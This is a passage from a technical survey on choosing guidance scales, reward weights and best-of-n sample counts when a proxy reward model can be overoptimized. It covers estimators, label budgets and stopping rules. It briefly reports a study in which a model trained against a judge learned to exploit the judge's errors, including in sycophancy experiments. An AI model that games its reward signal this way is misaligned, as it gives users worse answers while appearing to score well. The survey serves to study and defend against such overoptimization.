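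The same paper reports scores at several guidance scales on GenEval, which tests whether an image shows the requested objects, colours, numbers and positions. With ordinary classifier-free guidance, the overall score was 55.8% at ω = 5.5, 58.1% at 8.8, 59.6% at 14.1 and 56.5% at 16.1. Each score comes from 553 prompts and has a standard error of roughly 1.6 points, so the apparent peak could be chance. The results still suggest that moderate increases in scale do little harm to prompt matching, even if they damage the image in other ways.

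### Changing the scale during sampling

A constant guidance scale applies the same multiplier to early steps, which settle the layout of an image, and to late steps, which settle its details. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Jin, Shi and Gu, 2025) analyses the effect of each stage for a class that contains several kinds of image. Strong early guidance pulls every sample toward an exaggerated average of the class, so fewer samples become one of the rarer kinds. In the middle steps, guidance moves samples faster toward whichever kind is already closest, without changing which kind that is. Strong late guidance makes images of the same kind more alike in their details.

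They therefore tested a guidance scale that rises until the middle of sampling and then falls. The table gives results with ten sampling steps, where ω is the constant scale or the schedule's nominal scale.

| Scale ω | ImageReward, constant | ImageReward, weak–strong–weak | FID, constant | FID, weak–strong–weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.894 | 0.859 | 28.3 | 27.9 |
| 5 | 0.806 | 0.935 | 29.3 | 27.7 |
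| 7 | 0.553 | 0.950 | 32.9 | 28.5 |
| 9 | 0.223 | 0.932 | 39.0 | 30.3 |

Comparing the two methods at the same ω exaggerates the schedule's advantage, because the schedule applies its strongest guidance only in the middle of sampling. Its images at ω = 9 were about as saturated as those made with a constant scale of 3. Comparing each method's best score on each metric is fairer. By that comparison, the schedule improves ImageReward from 0.894 to 0.950 and FID from 28.3 to 27.7.

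Taking too few steps also caused much of the fall under a constant scale. At ω = 9, increasing the number of steps from 10 to 20 improved ImageReward from 0.223 to 0.820 and FID from 39.0 to 29.1. This probably helps explain why ImageReward fell as the scale increased here but rose in *Guidance Matters*, which used 50 steps. A poor result at a high scale can therefore come from numerical error in the sampler, which more steps can reduce, rather than from a flaw in the steering score.

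Other schedules vary the scale in different directions. Buzzard lowered it steadily during sampling, because late in the process both predictions lie close to the same word and their difference is mostly error. This moved the peak in BLEU from ω = 2.5 to 4 and made it higher. Dandapanthula and Boffi instead start weak and end at full strength. For normally distributed outputs with variance σ², they replace λ at time t, which runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished image, with

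$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lambda}{1 + 2\lambda v_t}, \qquad v_t = \frac{\sigma^2(1-t)^2}{(1-t)^2 + t^2\sigma^2}$$

The quantity $v_t$ measures how uncertain the finished image still is. With λ = 2 and σ = 1, the multiplier starts at 0.4 and rises to 2. In the paper's simple case, this changing multiplier corrects both the overshoot and the lost variance without extra computation.

They also tried the schedule on the image generator FLUX.1. When the reward was the amount of blue in the picture, constant guidance produced a flat blue image without the painter or the candles that the prompt asked for. The schedule kept them and still made the image very blue. The evidence is example images without human ratings, and the operator has to tune σ because real images have no single known variance.

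No guidance schedule helps when the gradient contains no useful information. In another of their examples, half of the outputs are near one point and half near another, and the reward is constant within each group but higher by R in the first. The gradient is therefore zero within each group, and guidance leaves the split at 50–50. Best-of-n puts a share of $1 - 2^{-n}$ in the higher-reward group. With λR = 2, the tilted distribution would put 88.1% there, which best-of-3 nearly matches at 87.5%. Larger values of n favor that group more than the tilted distribution does, so an operator who combines guidance with best-of-n has to choose both settings together.

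### What guidance improves on average

Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models*, proved that classifier-free guidance lowers the average of 1/p(c | x) compared with unguided sampling from the same starting noise. Here p(c | x) is the probability that output x belongs to the requested class. The main result assumes exact predictions and infinitely small steps.

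This average of 1/p depends mostly on the least recognizable images. If two images have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 5.6. If guidance changes them to 0.8 and 0.2, it falls to 3.1, even though the average probability is still 0.5 and the first image has become less recognizable. In a test on ImageNet with 20,000 images per scale, the average improved as the scale rose, but at every scale some images became less recognizable than their unguided versions.

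The theorem explains why guidance helps remove failed images, but it can't be used to find the best scale. It holds for every positive scale, and the quantity it proves will improve is a function of the classifier probability, which guidance already targets. It does not cover diversity or natural appearance, which suffer at high scales.

### Reward weights in token-by-token decoding

Language models that write one token at a time can be steered in a similar way. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the general rule. The probability of the next token $y_t$, given the prompt x and the text so far, is

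$$P(y_t) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1})\; e^{\,w\, r(x,\, y_{1:t})}$$

The weight w plays the role of the guidance scale.

This rule tilts each token's distribution, which generally differs from tilting the distribution of whole answers. Suppose the model is equally likely to write token A or token B. After A, the final reward is 0 or 2 with equal probability, and after B it is always 1. A scorer that estimates the average final reward gives both tokens a score of 1, so the rule picks A half the time. The tilted distribution over whole answers at λ = 1 would begin with A 61% of the time, because the exponential gives extra weight to the reward of 2.

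Optimization pressure also accumulates over longer answers. For small w, each token adds about w²/2 times the variance of the rewards among the possible next tokens. If their standard deviation is 0.2 throughout, w = 0.5 adds 0.005 nats per token, or 2.5 nats over 500 tokens. Doubling w or making the answer four times as long raises the total to about 10 nats. A weight that suits short answers may therefore be too strong for long ones.

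The rule also needs rewards for unfinished text, which a reward model trained on complete answers may score poorly. To address this, *LLMdoctor* (2026) extracts token-level rewards from human preference data and uses them to train a second model that guides the first. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* replaces manual tuning of the trade-off between helpfulness rewards and safety costs with a calibrated weight. The weight balances the two scores but does not correct errors in either.

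### How practitioners choose the scale

Most users keep the default or a value from earlier work. *Guidance Matters* used ω = 5.5 for Stable Diffusion XL, 4.5 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 4 for DiT-XL/2, a model that generates images by class. These values are far above the 1.1 to 1.3 that gave Ho and Salimans their best FID. The models differ, but the values are probably higher partly because a user usually looks at one or a few images and cares more that they match the prompt than that thousands of images would be as varied as real photographs. For a team generating training data or pictures of people, the lost variety could be a serious defect.

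Developers who tune the guidance scale themselves usually generate images at several scales and compare them by eye or with a preference model. If the preference model favours saturated images, it will lead them to choose too high a scale, even if they test more scales or generate more images. They can avoid relying on that model alone by checking the images against human ratings or other labelled samples.

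The same bias affects comparisons between guidance methods, because a new method may apply stronger guidance than its nominal scale suggests. *Guidance Matters* measures how far each method moves the prediction along the ordinary guidance direction and converts this into an effective scale. Z-Sampling, run at a nominal scale of 5.5, had an effective scale of 13.5 on one set of prompts. Its images scored higher on HPS v2 than those from ordinary guidance at 5.5 in 90% of cases, but in only 74% when ordinary guidance used a scale of 13.5.

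A default scale also depends on assumptions about the sampler and the prompts. Jin and colleagues found that a constant scale of 9 can work poorly with 10 steps and much better with 20, so an operator who cuts the number of steps to save time should check the scale again. An operator who uses one scale for every prompt is also assuming that the steering score is equally reliable on all of them.

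## Finding the peak with a sample of true scores

An operator who can check the true quality of some outputs can estimate the curve of quality against n directly. The operator draws a pool of outputs for each of a few hundred typical prompts, scores them all with the reward model, labels some or all of them with their true reward, and works out what best-of-n would have returned at each n. The labels can come from an answer key, a thorough set of software tests or human reviewers. Labeling with an answer key takes very little work, since 200 reference answers are enough to label 200 responses to each of 200 questions, or 40,000 in all, while human reviewers have to read every output they label.

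### One pool for every n

To estimate the whole curve from one saved pool, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, on a version of GPT-3 that answers questions with the help of a web browser, sort its N outputs by proxy reward, from $S_1$ (lowest) to $S_N$ (highest). They then average the winner's reward over every possible group of n outputs. Output i wins if the group contains it and the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 outputs below it. With r as the true reward, the average is

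$$\hat{f}(n) = \sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, r(S_i)$$

This is an unbiased estimate of best-of-n's expected true reward on that prompt, for every n up to N. Averaging over prompts gives the whole curve.

Suppose a pool has five outputs, and only the third and fourth in the ranking are correct. The table shows how often each output wins.

| Rank by proxy reward | True reward | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 5 |
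|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0 | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 1 | 20% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 1 | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0 | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Estimated accuracy | | 40% | 50% | 40% | 20% | 0% |

Five labels give five points on the curve, which peaks at n = 2. If outputs tie on proxy reward, the operator can give each the average true reward of the tied group, as Gui and colleagues do. This is equivalent to breaking ties at random.

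The estimate gets noisier as n approaches the pool size, N. The top output has a weight of n/N, so at n = N the estimate for each prompt depends on that output alone. The pool should therefore be several times larger than the largest n of interest. The estimate also cannot rule out a fall in quality when n is larger than N. Gui and colleagues prove that, for any measured curve, some other reward pattern gives almost the same values up to n = N but eventually brings quality back to the average of unselected outputs.

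### Solving for the number of samples

HedgeTune, by Khalaf and colleagues, first converts proxy rewards to percentiles and then looks for the setting where the curve's slope is zero. In a pool of N outputs, the k-th lowest can be assigned the percentile k/(N + 1), which is the average percentile of the k-th lowest of N random draws. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) uses the same property to get an unbiased measure of response quality from ranks.

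Differentiating the earlier integral for expected true reward with respect to n, as if n could be any positive number, gives the condition for the peak:

$$\int_0^1 m(u)\,(1 + n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

The factor $1 + n \ln u$ is negative below the percentile $e^{-1/n}$ and positive above it. At n = 10, a small increase in n moves probability from outputs below the 90.5th percentile to outputs above it. At the peak, this shift no longer changes the average true reward. HedgeTune replaces the integral with a sum over the labelled outputs, solves for n by a method such as bisection, and rounds it to a whole number.

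Khalaf and colleagues check the method on an example in which m(u) is proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$. Expected true reward is then proportional to

$$\frac{n}{(n+12)(n+13)}$$

which is highest at n = √156, or about 12.5. Best-of-12 and best-of-13 are exactly equally good, and HedgeTune finds this peak.

A low point also meets this condition, and a curve that only rises never meets it, so it is safer to plot the whole estimated curve before choosing n. For best-of-n, the pool estimate already provides that curve.

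### Solving for the temperature

In soft best-of-n, n is fixed and the operator adjusts the inverse temperature λ. If a pool has percentiles $U_1, \ldots, U_n$, HedgeTune picks candidate i with a probability $P_i$ proportional to $e^{\lambda U_i}$. As λ rises, $P_i$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dP_i}{d\lambda} = P_i\,(U_i - \bar{U}), \qquad \bar{U} = \sum_j P_j U_j$$

Candidates above the weighted average percentile gain probability and those below it lose some. Multiplying each rate by the candidate's true reward and adding the results gives the covariance of true reward and percentile within that pool. With V as the percentile of the selected output, the condition for the peak is

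$$\mathbb{E}_{U_1,\ldots,U_n}\left[\mathrm{Cov}\left(m(V),\, V \mid U_1,\ldots,U_n\right)\right] = 0$$

A positive covariance means that, among the candidates the method is likely to pick, those with higher scores are still better on average, so raising λ helps. When the covariance is zero, raising λ slightly gains nothing. When it is negative, lowering λ helps.

Suppose a pool has three candidates at percentiles 0.2, 0.6 and 1, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 0.5. Picking at random and always taking the top score both give an expected true reward of 0.5. The covariance is zero at λ = 2.5, where the three probabilities are 9%, 24% and 67% and the expected true reward is 0.58.

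The main text of Khalaf and colleagues gives a simpler condition, which sets the covariance over the picks from all pools together to zero. The correct condition, derived in their appendix, averages the covariances within pools. The two differ because some pools contain better candidates than others at any λ, and they agree only in the limit of very large pools. Khalaf and colleagues also note that their single-peak theorem does not cover soft best-of-n and that standard density estimates made the calculation unstable. Computing the expected true reward at a grid of λ values from the saved pools avoids that instability.

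### What the experiments tested

In the synthetic experiment with 60,000 summaries of one post, Khalaf and colleagues reversed the proxy for the top 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of responses and tried up to 1,000 samples. They measured how often the selected response beat a random one by at least 10% in true reward. The roughly 10% advantage of soft best-of-n over ordinary best-of-n is in this measure, not average score. HedgeTune found the peak for both best-of-n and best-of-Poisson.

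The second experiment used trained reward models, following the setup of *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote 12,600 responses to each prompt, and AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, supplied the true rewards. Khalaf and colleagues trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 comparisons, with either none or 25% of the labels wrong, and repeated each run with four random seeds. They tested the proxies on 800 prompts, or about 10 million responses.

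In some runs, true reward rose and then fell, and this pattern was clearer when the labels had errors or there were fewer comparisons. In those runs, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ reached about the same peak as best-of-n and then stayed nearly level as n grew. In other runs, the proxy conflicted with true reward from the start, and the best settings were n = 1 and λ = 0. A few curves fell or stayed flat before rising at large n. In slides for the paper, the researchers also report benefits on the difficult question sets MMLU-Pro and GPQA, with reward models of up to 8 billion parameters.

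These results show that a good setting often exists. They give little evidence of how many labels are needed to find it, because AlpacaRM could label every response. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* tests an extension of HedgeTune more realistically. Its scores are average log-probabilities from four small language models. It uses 200 GSM8K questions to set the weight on each model's score, then tests the result on the other 1,119 questions. The table shows accuracy averaged over pool sizes from 20 to 200.

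| Model that writes the answers | Single sample | Strongest best-of-n baseline | Calibrated, soft selection | Calibrated, top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 60.1% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 64.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% |

Calibration added one to three points for the three weaker models and nothing for the strongest. Most of the improvement over a single sample came from selection itself. A second experiment, on multiple-choice science questions with pictures, used an artificial proxy that was wrong at a chosen rate. When the proxy was right less than about 40% of the time, calibration restricted to λ ≥ 0 set λ to zero, which ignores the proxy. Without that restriction, λ became negative and accuracy improved, because a proxy that usually prefers wrong answers is still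 informative.

### How quickly labels run out

Suppose an operator labels M outputs drawn at random and gives each a weight of $w = n u^{n-1}$ to estimate the quality of best-of-n. As n grows, a few outputs near the top receive nearly all the weight. The effective sample size is the number of best-of-n picks that would give about the same precision if the operator labelled them directly. It equals the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. The average weight is 1, and the average squared weight is

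$$\int_0^1 n^2 u^{2n-2}\,du = \frac{n^2}{2n-1}$$

so the effective sample size is about

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{M(2n-1)}{n^2}$$

For large n this is roughly 2M/n. A thousand random labels give about the same precision as 190 direct measurements at n = 10 and 20 at n = 100. If about half of the selected answers are correct, the standard error is 3.6 percentage points at n = 10 and 11 points at n = 100, which is larger than most declines researchers have measured. At n = 100, matching the precision of 1,000 direct measurements would take about 50,000 random labels.

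The operator could instead draw 1,000 separate groups of 100 outputs and label only the winner of each group. Every label then counts fully toward the estimate for n = 100, but the operator has to generate 100,000 outputs, and the labels are little use for estimating n = 10.

### Labelling more of the top

A compromise is to label the upper part of the ranking more densely. The operator can divide the ranking into the bottom half, the next quarter, the next eighth and so on, ending with the top 1/512, and label the same number of outputs in each of these ten bands. The operator then weights each band's results by how often best-of-n picks from that band. Sorting outputs into bands requires only proxy scores, which are usually much cheaper than labels. The table compares the two designs for 1,000 labels, with standard errors for an accuracy near 50%.

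| Samples n | Effective labels, random | Standard error | Effective labels, ten bands | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 points | 300 | 2.9 points |
| 10 | 190 | 3.6 points | 530 | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 20 | 11 points | 490 | 2.3 points |
| 1,000 | 2 | 35 points | 100 | 5.0 points |

The banded design is less precise for a single sample but gives nearly constant precision from n = 10 to n = 100. These figures treat labels as independent, but outputs for the same prompt share its difficulty, so 1,000 labels spread over 1,000 prompts are more informative than 1,000 labels on 50 prompts. Gui and colleagues account for this by resampling whole prompts when they compute margins of error.

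*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) studies a related problem, how to correct a judge model before training another model against it. In experiments on writing clinical notes and on sycophancy, labeling the model's ordinary outputs did not remove the judge's error, and the model then learned to exploit it. The same number of labels reduced the exploitation when the researchers chose the outputs using a version of the model already optimized against the judge. Best-of-n optimizes less aggressively than such training, but its picks also differ from ordinary outputs, so choosing outputs to label in a similar way probably helps there too.

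### Separate settings for different prompts

Because of the winner's curse, the highest point on an estimated curve tends to overstate how well the chosen setting will work. A second set of prompts gives a fairer estimate. Gui and colleagues tested this approach on PPE, a public dataset with 32 responses per prompt from four language models. They combined 13 reward models with five tests and split the prompts for each of the 65 combinations in half. If the top eighth of outputs on one half had a lower true reward than the average output, they limited n to its best value on that half; otherwise they kept n = 32. They measured the result on the other half, then swapped the halves.

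The limit improved accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points over using best-of-32 everywhere. Nearly all of the benefit came from the six combinations with a below-average top eighth, all on the programming test MBPP+, where the limit gained 9.2 points. Soft best-of-n, with λ tuned on the same half, gained the same amount. The best n on this test was 2 for Eurus-RM-7B and 1 for three other reward models. One of these three, Nemotron-340B, was by far the largest by parameter count, and it lost 7.6 points by n = 32.

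A single small n for all five tests would have removed these losses but also given up gains on the other four, where the top eighth was always better than average. However, separate settings need more labels for the same precision, since dividing a fixed number of labels equally among four kinds of prompt doubles the standard error for each. Quality often changes slowly near the peak, so separate settings are mainly worthwhile when the best settings differ by a factor of about ten, or when selection helps on some prompts and harms on others. Broad groups, such as programming and open-ended writing, are a reasonable start.

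### Extrapolating from a small n

Since measuring quality takes fewer labels at small n, an operator could fit a curve there and extrapolate to the peak. The formula by Gao and colleagues, $R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where d is the square root of the KL divergence, has only two constants, so two measurements are enough to fit it. But small measurement errors can greatly change the estimated peak. In the earlier example with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true peak is at 147 samples. Suppose the operator measures quality exactly at n = 4 but is off by 0.05 at n = 16, a typical error with about 3,300 random labels.

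| Error at n = 16 | Fitted peak | True gain at that n, as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 42 samples | 97% |
| 0 | 147 samples | 100% |
| +0.05 | 2,100 samples | 92% |

The peak's location varies by a factor of 50, but if the formula holds, a bad choice of n lowers quality only a little. The bigger risk is that the formula fails at much larger n, because measurements at n = 16 almost never include the rare exploits that lower quality there. A fitted curve can suggest which larger n to test next, but the operator still needs labels on some of the outputs that best-of-n would pick at that n.

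### When the model or the prompts change

Khalaf and colleagues describe HedgeTune as a one-time offline calibration. It is valid only while the reference model, the reward model and the mix of prompts stay the same, because m(u) depends on all three.

If only the reward model changes, the operator can rescore and re-sort the saved outputs and reuse their labels. But labels concentrated at the top of the old ranking may be scattered through the new one, so the top of the new ranking may need more labels. A new reference model produces different outputs, which need new labels. If only the mix of prompt types changes, the operator can average the saved curves again with new weights.

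A small regular check can show when to recalibrate. Labelling 400 of the outputs users receive gives an estimate of accuracy with a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points. Accuracy could also fall because the questions have become harder, so the operator should label some unselected outputs for the same prompts to see whether the advantage of selection has shrunk.

### A stronger model in place of true labels

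For open-ended answers, operators often replace human labels with ratings from a stronger model, called a judge. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025), which studies reward models for questions about images, uses a judge for the pool estimate. It draws 64 answers per question and treats GPT-4o's ratings as the true reward.

Random errors in the judge's ratings do not move the peak. If a judge grades answers as right or wrong and mislabels 10% of them regardless of their proxy reward, every difference along the curve shrinks to 80% of its true size, and about 56% more labels make up for the lost precision. Errors that the judge shares with the reward model, as a gold model does with its proxies, are more harmful because they move the estimated peak toward too much optimization.

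In the earlier model of rare exploits, one output in 200 is worthless but always gets the highest proxy reward. Suppose the judge recognizes some of these exploits and gives the rest the top rating of 1.

| Exploits the judge also overrates | Estimated best n | Quality according to the judge | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 20 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| 90% | 49 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
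| 100% | no peak | approaches 1 | approaches 0 |

Using a judge that misses half of the exploits still leads to a good setting. If the judge misses nearly all of them, the chosen number of samples is more than three times too high, and the judge's scores show an improvement even though quality has fallen.

Nakano and colleagues encountered a mild form of this problem. They predicted human preference with a second reward model, trained on separate data from the one that selected the answers. Its predictions closely matched human judgements for up to 64 samples, but they expected it to be too optimistic with enough samples, because selection would eventually exploit its errors too. Using separate training data removes only the errors that come from chance differences between the two datasets. If the annotators for both datasets prefer long answers, both models will learn that preference.

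Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. In a simple case with equally accurate models whose errors all have a correlation of η with one another, *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* derives a formula under which m models are worth

$$\frac{m}{1 + \eta(m-1)}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten judges are worth 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than two.

A small set of true labels can correct the judge's estimates. The operator rates every output in the pools with the judge and computes the curve of judged reward against n. For each n, the operator then averages the true reward minus the judged reward over the labelled outputs, weighting each output by its chance of being selected by best-of-n, and adds the result to the curve. If about half of the answers are correct and the judge is wrong on 10% of all answers, this method needs at most 40% as many true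 labels as using true labels alone. This reduction disappears if the judge is wrong much more often near the top of the ranking, which true labels on outputs there would reveal.

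## Choosing a stopping point without true scores

An operator without true labels cannot locate the peak from proxy scores alone. Suppose two tasks produce identical scores. On the first, true reward equals the proxy percentile, so m(u) = u and more samples always help. On the second, m(u) = u − u¹⁰, as in the earlier example where the very highest-scoring outputs are worthless.

| Samples n | True reward if m(u) = u | True reward if m(u) = u − u¹⁰ |
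|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.08 |

A rule that uses only the scores has to choose the same n for both tasks. The same scores also fit many other curves, so n = 9, which loses at most 0.10 on either task, would be a reasonable compromise only if these two were the only possibilities. For questions with right and wrong answers, Yano and colleagues use separate score distributions for correct and incorrect answers, but an unlabelled pool shows only the mixture of the two. Any share of the outputs at a given percentile could be correct, so the mixture is compatible with every m(u) between 0 and 1.

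A stopping rule without labels needs an assumption about how the proxy's scores relate to true quality. Aouad and colleagues, for example, recommend setting the KL budget from the number of training comparisons. Other rules rely on a limit on the proxy's error, the shape of the score distribution, or warning signs in the scores.

### A limit on the angle between two rewards

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the proxy is within a known distance of the true reward. They stop optimizing as soon as some true reward within that distance would start to fall. Their setting is reinforcement learning in problems with a finite number of states and actions. They describe a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by how often it takes each action a in each state s, with later steps counting for less. If η(s, a) is this frequency and R(s, a)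 is the reward, the policy's expected reward is

$$J_R = \sum_{s,a} \eta(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

This is a dot product, so each reward function acts as a direction in space. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and training moves through it toward higher proxy reward. The error is measured as the angle between the proxy and true reward directions, after removing any part of either that no policy can affect. The angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

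Inside the solid, training can move straight along the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction is less than 90°, the true reward rises too. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow that face, and later faces turn it further from the proxy's direction. Once the path points more than 90° away from the true reward's direction, the true reward falls.

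The stopping rule follows from adding two angles. Suppose the true reward is at most θ away from the proxy, and the next training step is at an angle φ to the proxy. The step could then be as much as φ + θ away from the true reward. Some permitted true reward falls if this sum exceeds 90°, which is the same as

$$\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$$

The left-hand side is the proxy reward gained by the step, divided by the length of the step and the length of the proxy's reward vector. It can be computed without true scores. If training stops at the first step that meets the condition, no permitted true reward has fallen along the way. Karwowski and colleagues also prove that this stopping point has the best worst case, provided that the proxy gain per unit of distance keeps shrinking. Their pseudocode reverses the inequality, which would normally end training before the first step.

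In tests on small grids, trees and randomly generated problems, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases. The early-stopping rule prevented all of these falls, but it also gave up reward, between 10% and 44% on average depending on the kind and size of problem. The rule stops when the first permitted true reward starts to fall, while most of the others, usually including the actual one, are still rising. The loss was smaller when the angle was small.

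### The angle rule for best-of-n

Those percentages come from artificial problems and say little about language models. The geometry does carry over to a single prompt, because choosing one answer is a decision problem with only one state. Suppose the prompt has a very large number of equally likely answers, and the proxy reward is the percentile. The cosine of the angle between the two rewards is then the correlation between proxy percentile and true reward. For the step from n samples to n + 1,

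$$\cos\varphi = \frac{\sqrt{12}}{(n+1)(n+2)}\sqrt{\frac{4n^2-1}{n}}$$

This shrinks steadily as n grows, so the worst-case guarantee applies. The table shows where the rule stops.

| Correlation is at least | Angle is at most | Stop at n | Average percentile of the pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 45° | 3 | 75% |
| 0.87 | 30° | 4 | 80% |
| 0.94 | 20° | 6 | 86% |
| 0.985 | 10° | 10 | 91% |
| 0.996 | 5° | 17 | 94% |

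In the second of the two opening tasks, the correlation is 0.73. An operator who knew only that it was at least 0.73 would stop at n = 3, which happens to be the true peak. In the first task, where the correlation is 1, the same operator would also stop at n = 3 and get a true reward of 0.75 instead of the 0.99 that 100 samples would have given. The rule is very cautious even for excellent reward models, because a model with a correlation of 0.985 can still rank a small group of bad outputs highest.

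The operator also needs a way to set the bound. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the learning method and the amount of training data, or measuring it with expert evaluations. Measuring it requires true labels, but fewer than measuring the curve at large n, because the correlation is an average over ordinary outputs. With about 400 random labels for one prompt, the operator could estimate a correlation of 0.73 with a standard error of roughly 0.02. If the assumed angle is too small, the guarantee no longer holds, and in the worst case the true reward falls as far as it would have without early stopping.

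### Adapting to the shape of the scores

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust the selection rule to the proxy scores of each prompt. They scale scores to lie between 0 and 1, sort them from highest to lowest, and apply an estimator from extreme-value statistics, the Hill estimator, to the top K:

$$\hat\kappa = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ln\frac{1-r_{(K+1)}}{1-r_{(i)}}$$

Here $r_{(i)}$ is the i-th highest score. The estimate is large when many outputs score close to 1 and small when such scores are rare. Hsu and colleagues call the first case heavy-tailed. Earlier, we used that term differently, for very large errors in an unbounded score.

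The estimate sets a number a between 1 and 2, and the method then draws one candidate with a probability proportional to w:

$$a = 1 + \frac{\hat\kappa}{\hat\kappa+\kappa_0}, \qquad w = \left[1+(a-1)\frac{r}{T}\right]^{1/(a-1)}$$

T is a temperature and κ₀ is a constant. As a approaches 1, the weight becomes $e^{r/T}$ and the method becomes soft best-of-n. At a = 2 the weight is 1 + r/T, which favours high scores much less.

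Suppose the five highest scores for one prompt are 0.98, 0.96, 0.92, 0.90 and 0.80, and for another they are 0.30, 0.28, 0.27, 0.26 and 0.25. With K = 4, the estimates are 1.38 and 0.04. If κ₀ = 0.1, a is 1.93 for the first prompt and 1.27 for the second. At T = 0.1, an output scoring 1 would then get 1.9 times the weight of one scoring 0.5 on the first prompt, and 5.3 times the weight on the second. With soft best-of-n at the same temperature, the ratio would be 148 on both prompts.

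The argument for this adjustment compares upper bounds on regret. When high scores are rare, the exponential weight gains more proxy reward and adds little error. When high scores are common, Hsu and colleagues conclude that the flatter weight is safer, because they assume the error term dominates. But their formulas do not support that conclusion for every proxy. For large κ, the extra error and the extra gain both shrink in proportion to 1/κ, so which weight has the smaller bound depends on the temperature and the proxy's root-mean-square error, not on κ. With enough samples and T = 0.1, the flatter weight has the smaller bound only if that root-mean-square error is above about 0.018, which an operator cannot check without true labels.

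The choice of κ₀ raises a similar problem. Most of the experiments set κ₀ to the median estimate across prompts, so a is above 1.5 for half of the prompts and below it for the rest, regardless of how good the reward model is.

Still, the method did well in tests by Hsu and colleagues, who used three language models with two to seven billion parameters, four reward models, and questions from GSM8K, MATH and MMLU. They also tested open-ended prompts, with a separate reward model as a proxy for true quality. As the number of samples grew to 1,024, performance often rose and then fell with best-of-n and soft best-of-n, while it levelled off early with the flat weight. The adaptive method beat both best-of-n and the flat weight for Mistral-7B with Gemma-RM on MATH. It roughly matched best-of-n for Llama-3-3B with Llama-RM on MMLU, and the flat weight for Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-RM on GSM8K. The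 comparisons did not include a fixed value of a between 1 and 2, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from adapting to each prompt and how much from using a moderate weight everywhere.

The method is also less suited to small pools. The standard error of the Hill estimate is roughly its value divided by √K, and Hsu and colleagues set K to √N, where N is the number of samples. The error is therefore about 18% with 1,024 samples but 50% with 16. They warn that the estimate can be noisy below 50 samples and can be misleading when the scores form several separate clusters. They also say that κ₀ and K need validation, which requires true labels.

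### Small margins between top candidates

A simpler warning sign is a narrow gap between the two highest scores. Dalal and colleagues examined 2,770 selections made by beam search on high-school biology questions, with Mistral-7B as the language model and perplexity as the score. In 44.3% of them, the top two candidates' scores differed by less than 0.1. In one case, the path with the correct answer lost by 0.009. Accuracy on these questions was 59.7% with a beam of width 4 and 63.0% without selection.

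Dalal and colleagues propose checking such margins before widening a search, because their formula for the largest useful pool depends on a quality gap and a noise level that cannot be observed directly. But they report margins for only one subject and one scorer and tested no beam wider than 4, which is too little to show whether margins predict where accuracy peaks.

There are also reasons to expect margins to predict it poorly. If scores are percentiles, the average margin between the top two of n outputs is 1/(n + 1), or 0.06 for 16 outputs and 0.01 for 100, even when the scorer is perfect. A narrow margin does no harm if both candidates are good. The meaning of a margin of 0.1 also depends on the scale of the scores.

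A wide gap doesn't show that the top answer is good either. With the Cauchy noise in the earlier example, an answer that scored 10 was usually far ahead of the other candidates but was correct only 55% of the time. An exploit that the reward model greatly overrates would also create a wide gap. A narrow gap mostly shows that the scorer has little basis for choosing between the top candidates, so gains are likely to be small, but quality won't necessarily fall.

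### Small pilot runs

Dalal and colleagues also suggest a pilot run that compares width 2 with width 1 on a small validation set. It needs a small number of true labels. The run can show that a scorer doesn't help, but it is much less useful for deciding how hard to optimize.

*ROC-N-Reroll* (Dorner et al., 2026) proves that, for both best-of-n and rejection sampling, accuracy with a lot of computation generally can't be predicted from results with little. Accuracy on a question depends on the verifier's ROC curve, which plots the share of correct answers it accepts against the share of incorrect ones as its threshold varies. The part of the curve with the strictest thresholds determines accuracy at large n but has little effect on accuracy at small n. Experiments with Qwen and Llama models on GSM8K and MATH-500 agreed with the theory.

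The earlier model of rare exploits shows how little a pilot may reveal. Suppose one output in 1,000 is an exploit.

| Samples n | True reward with a perfect scorer | True reward with rare exploits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.665 |
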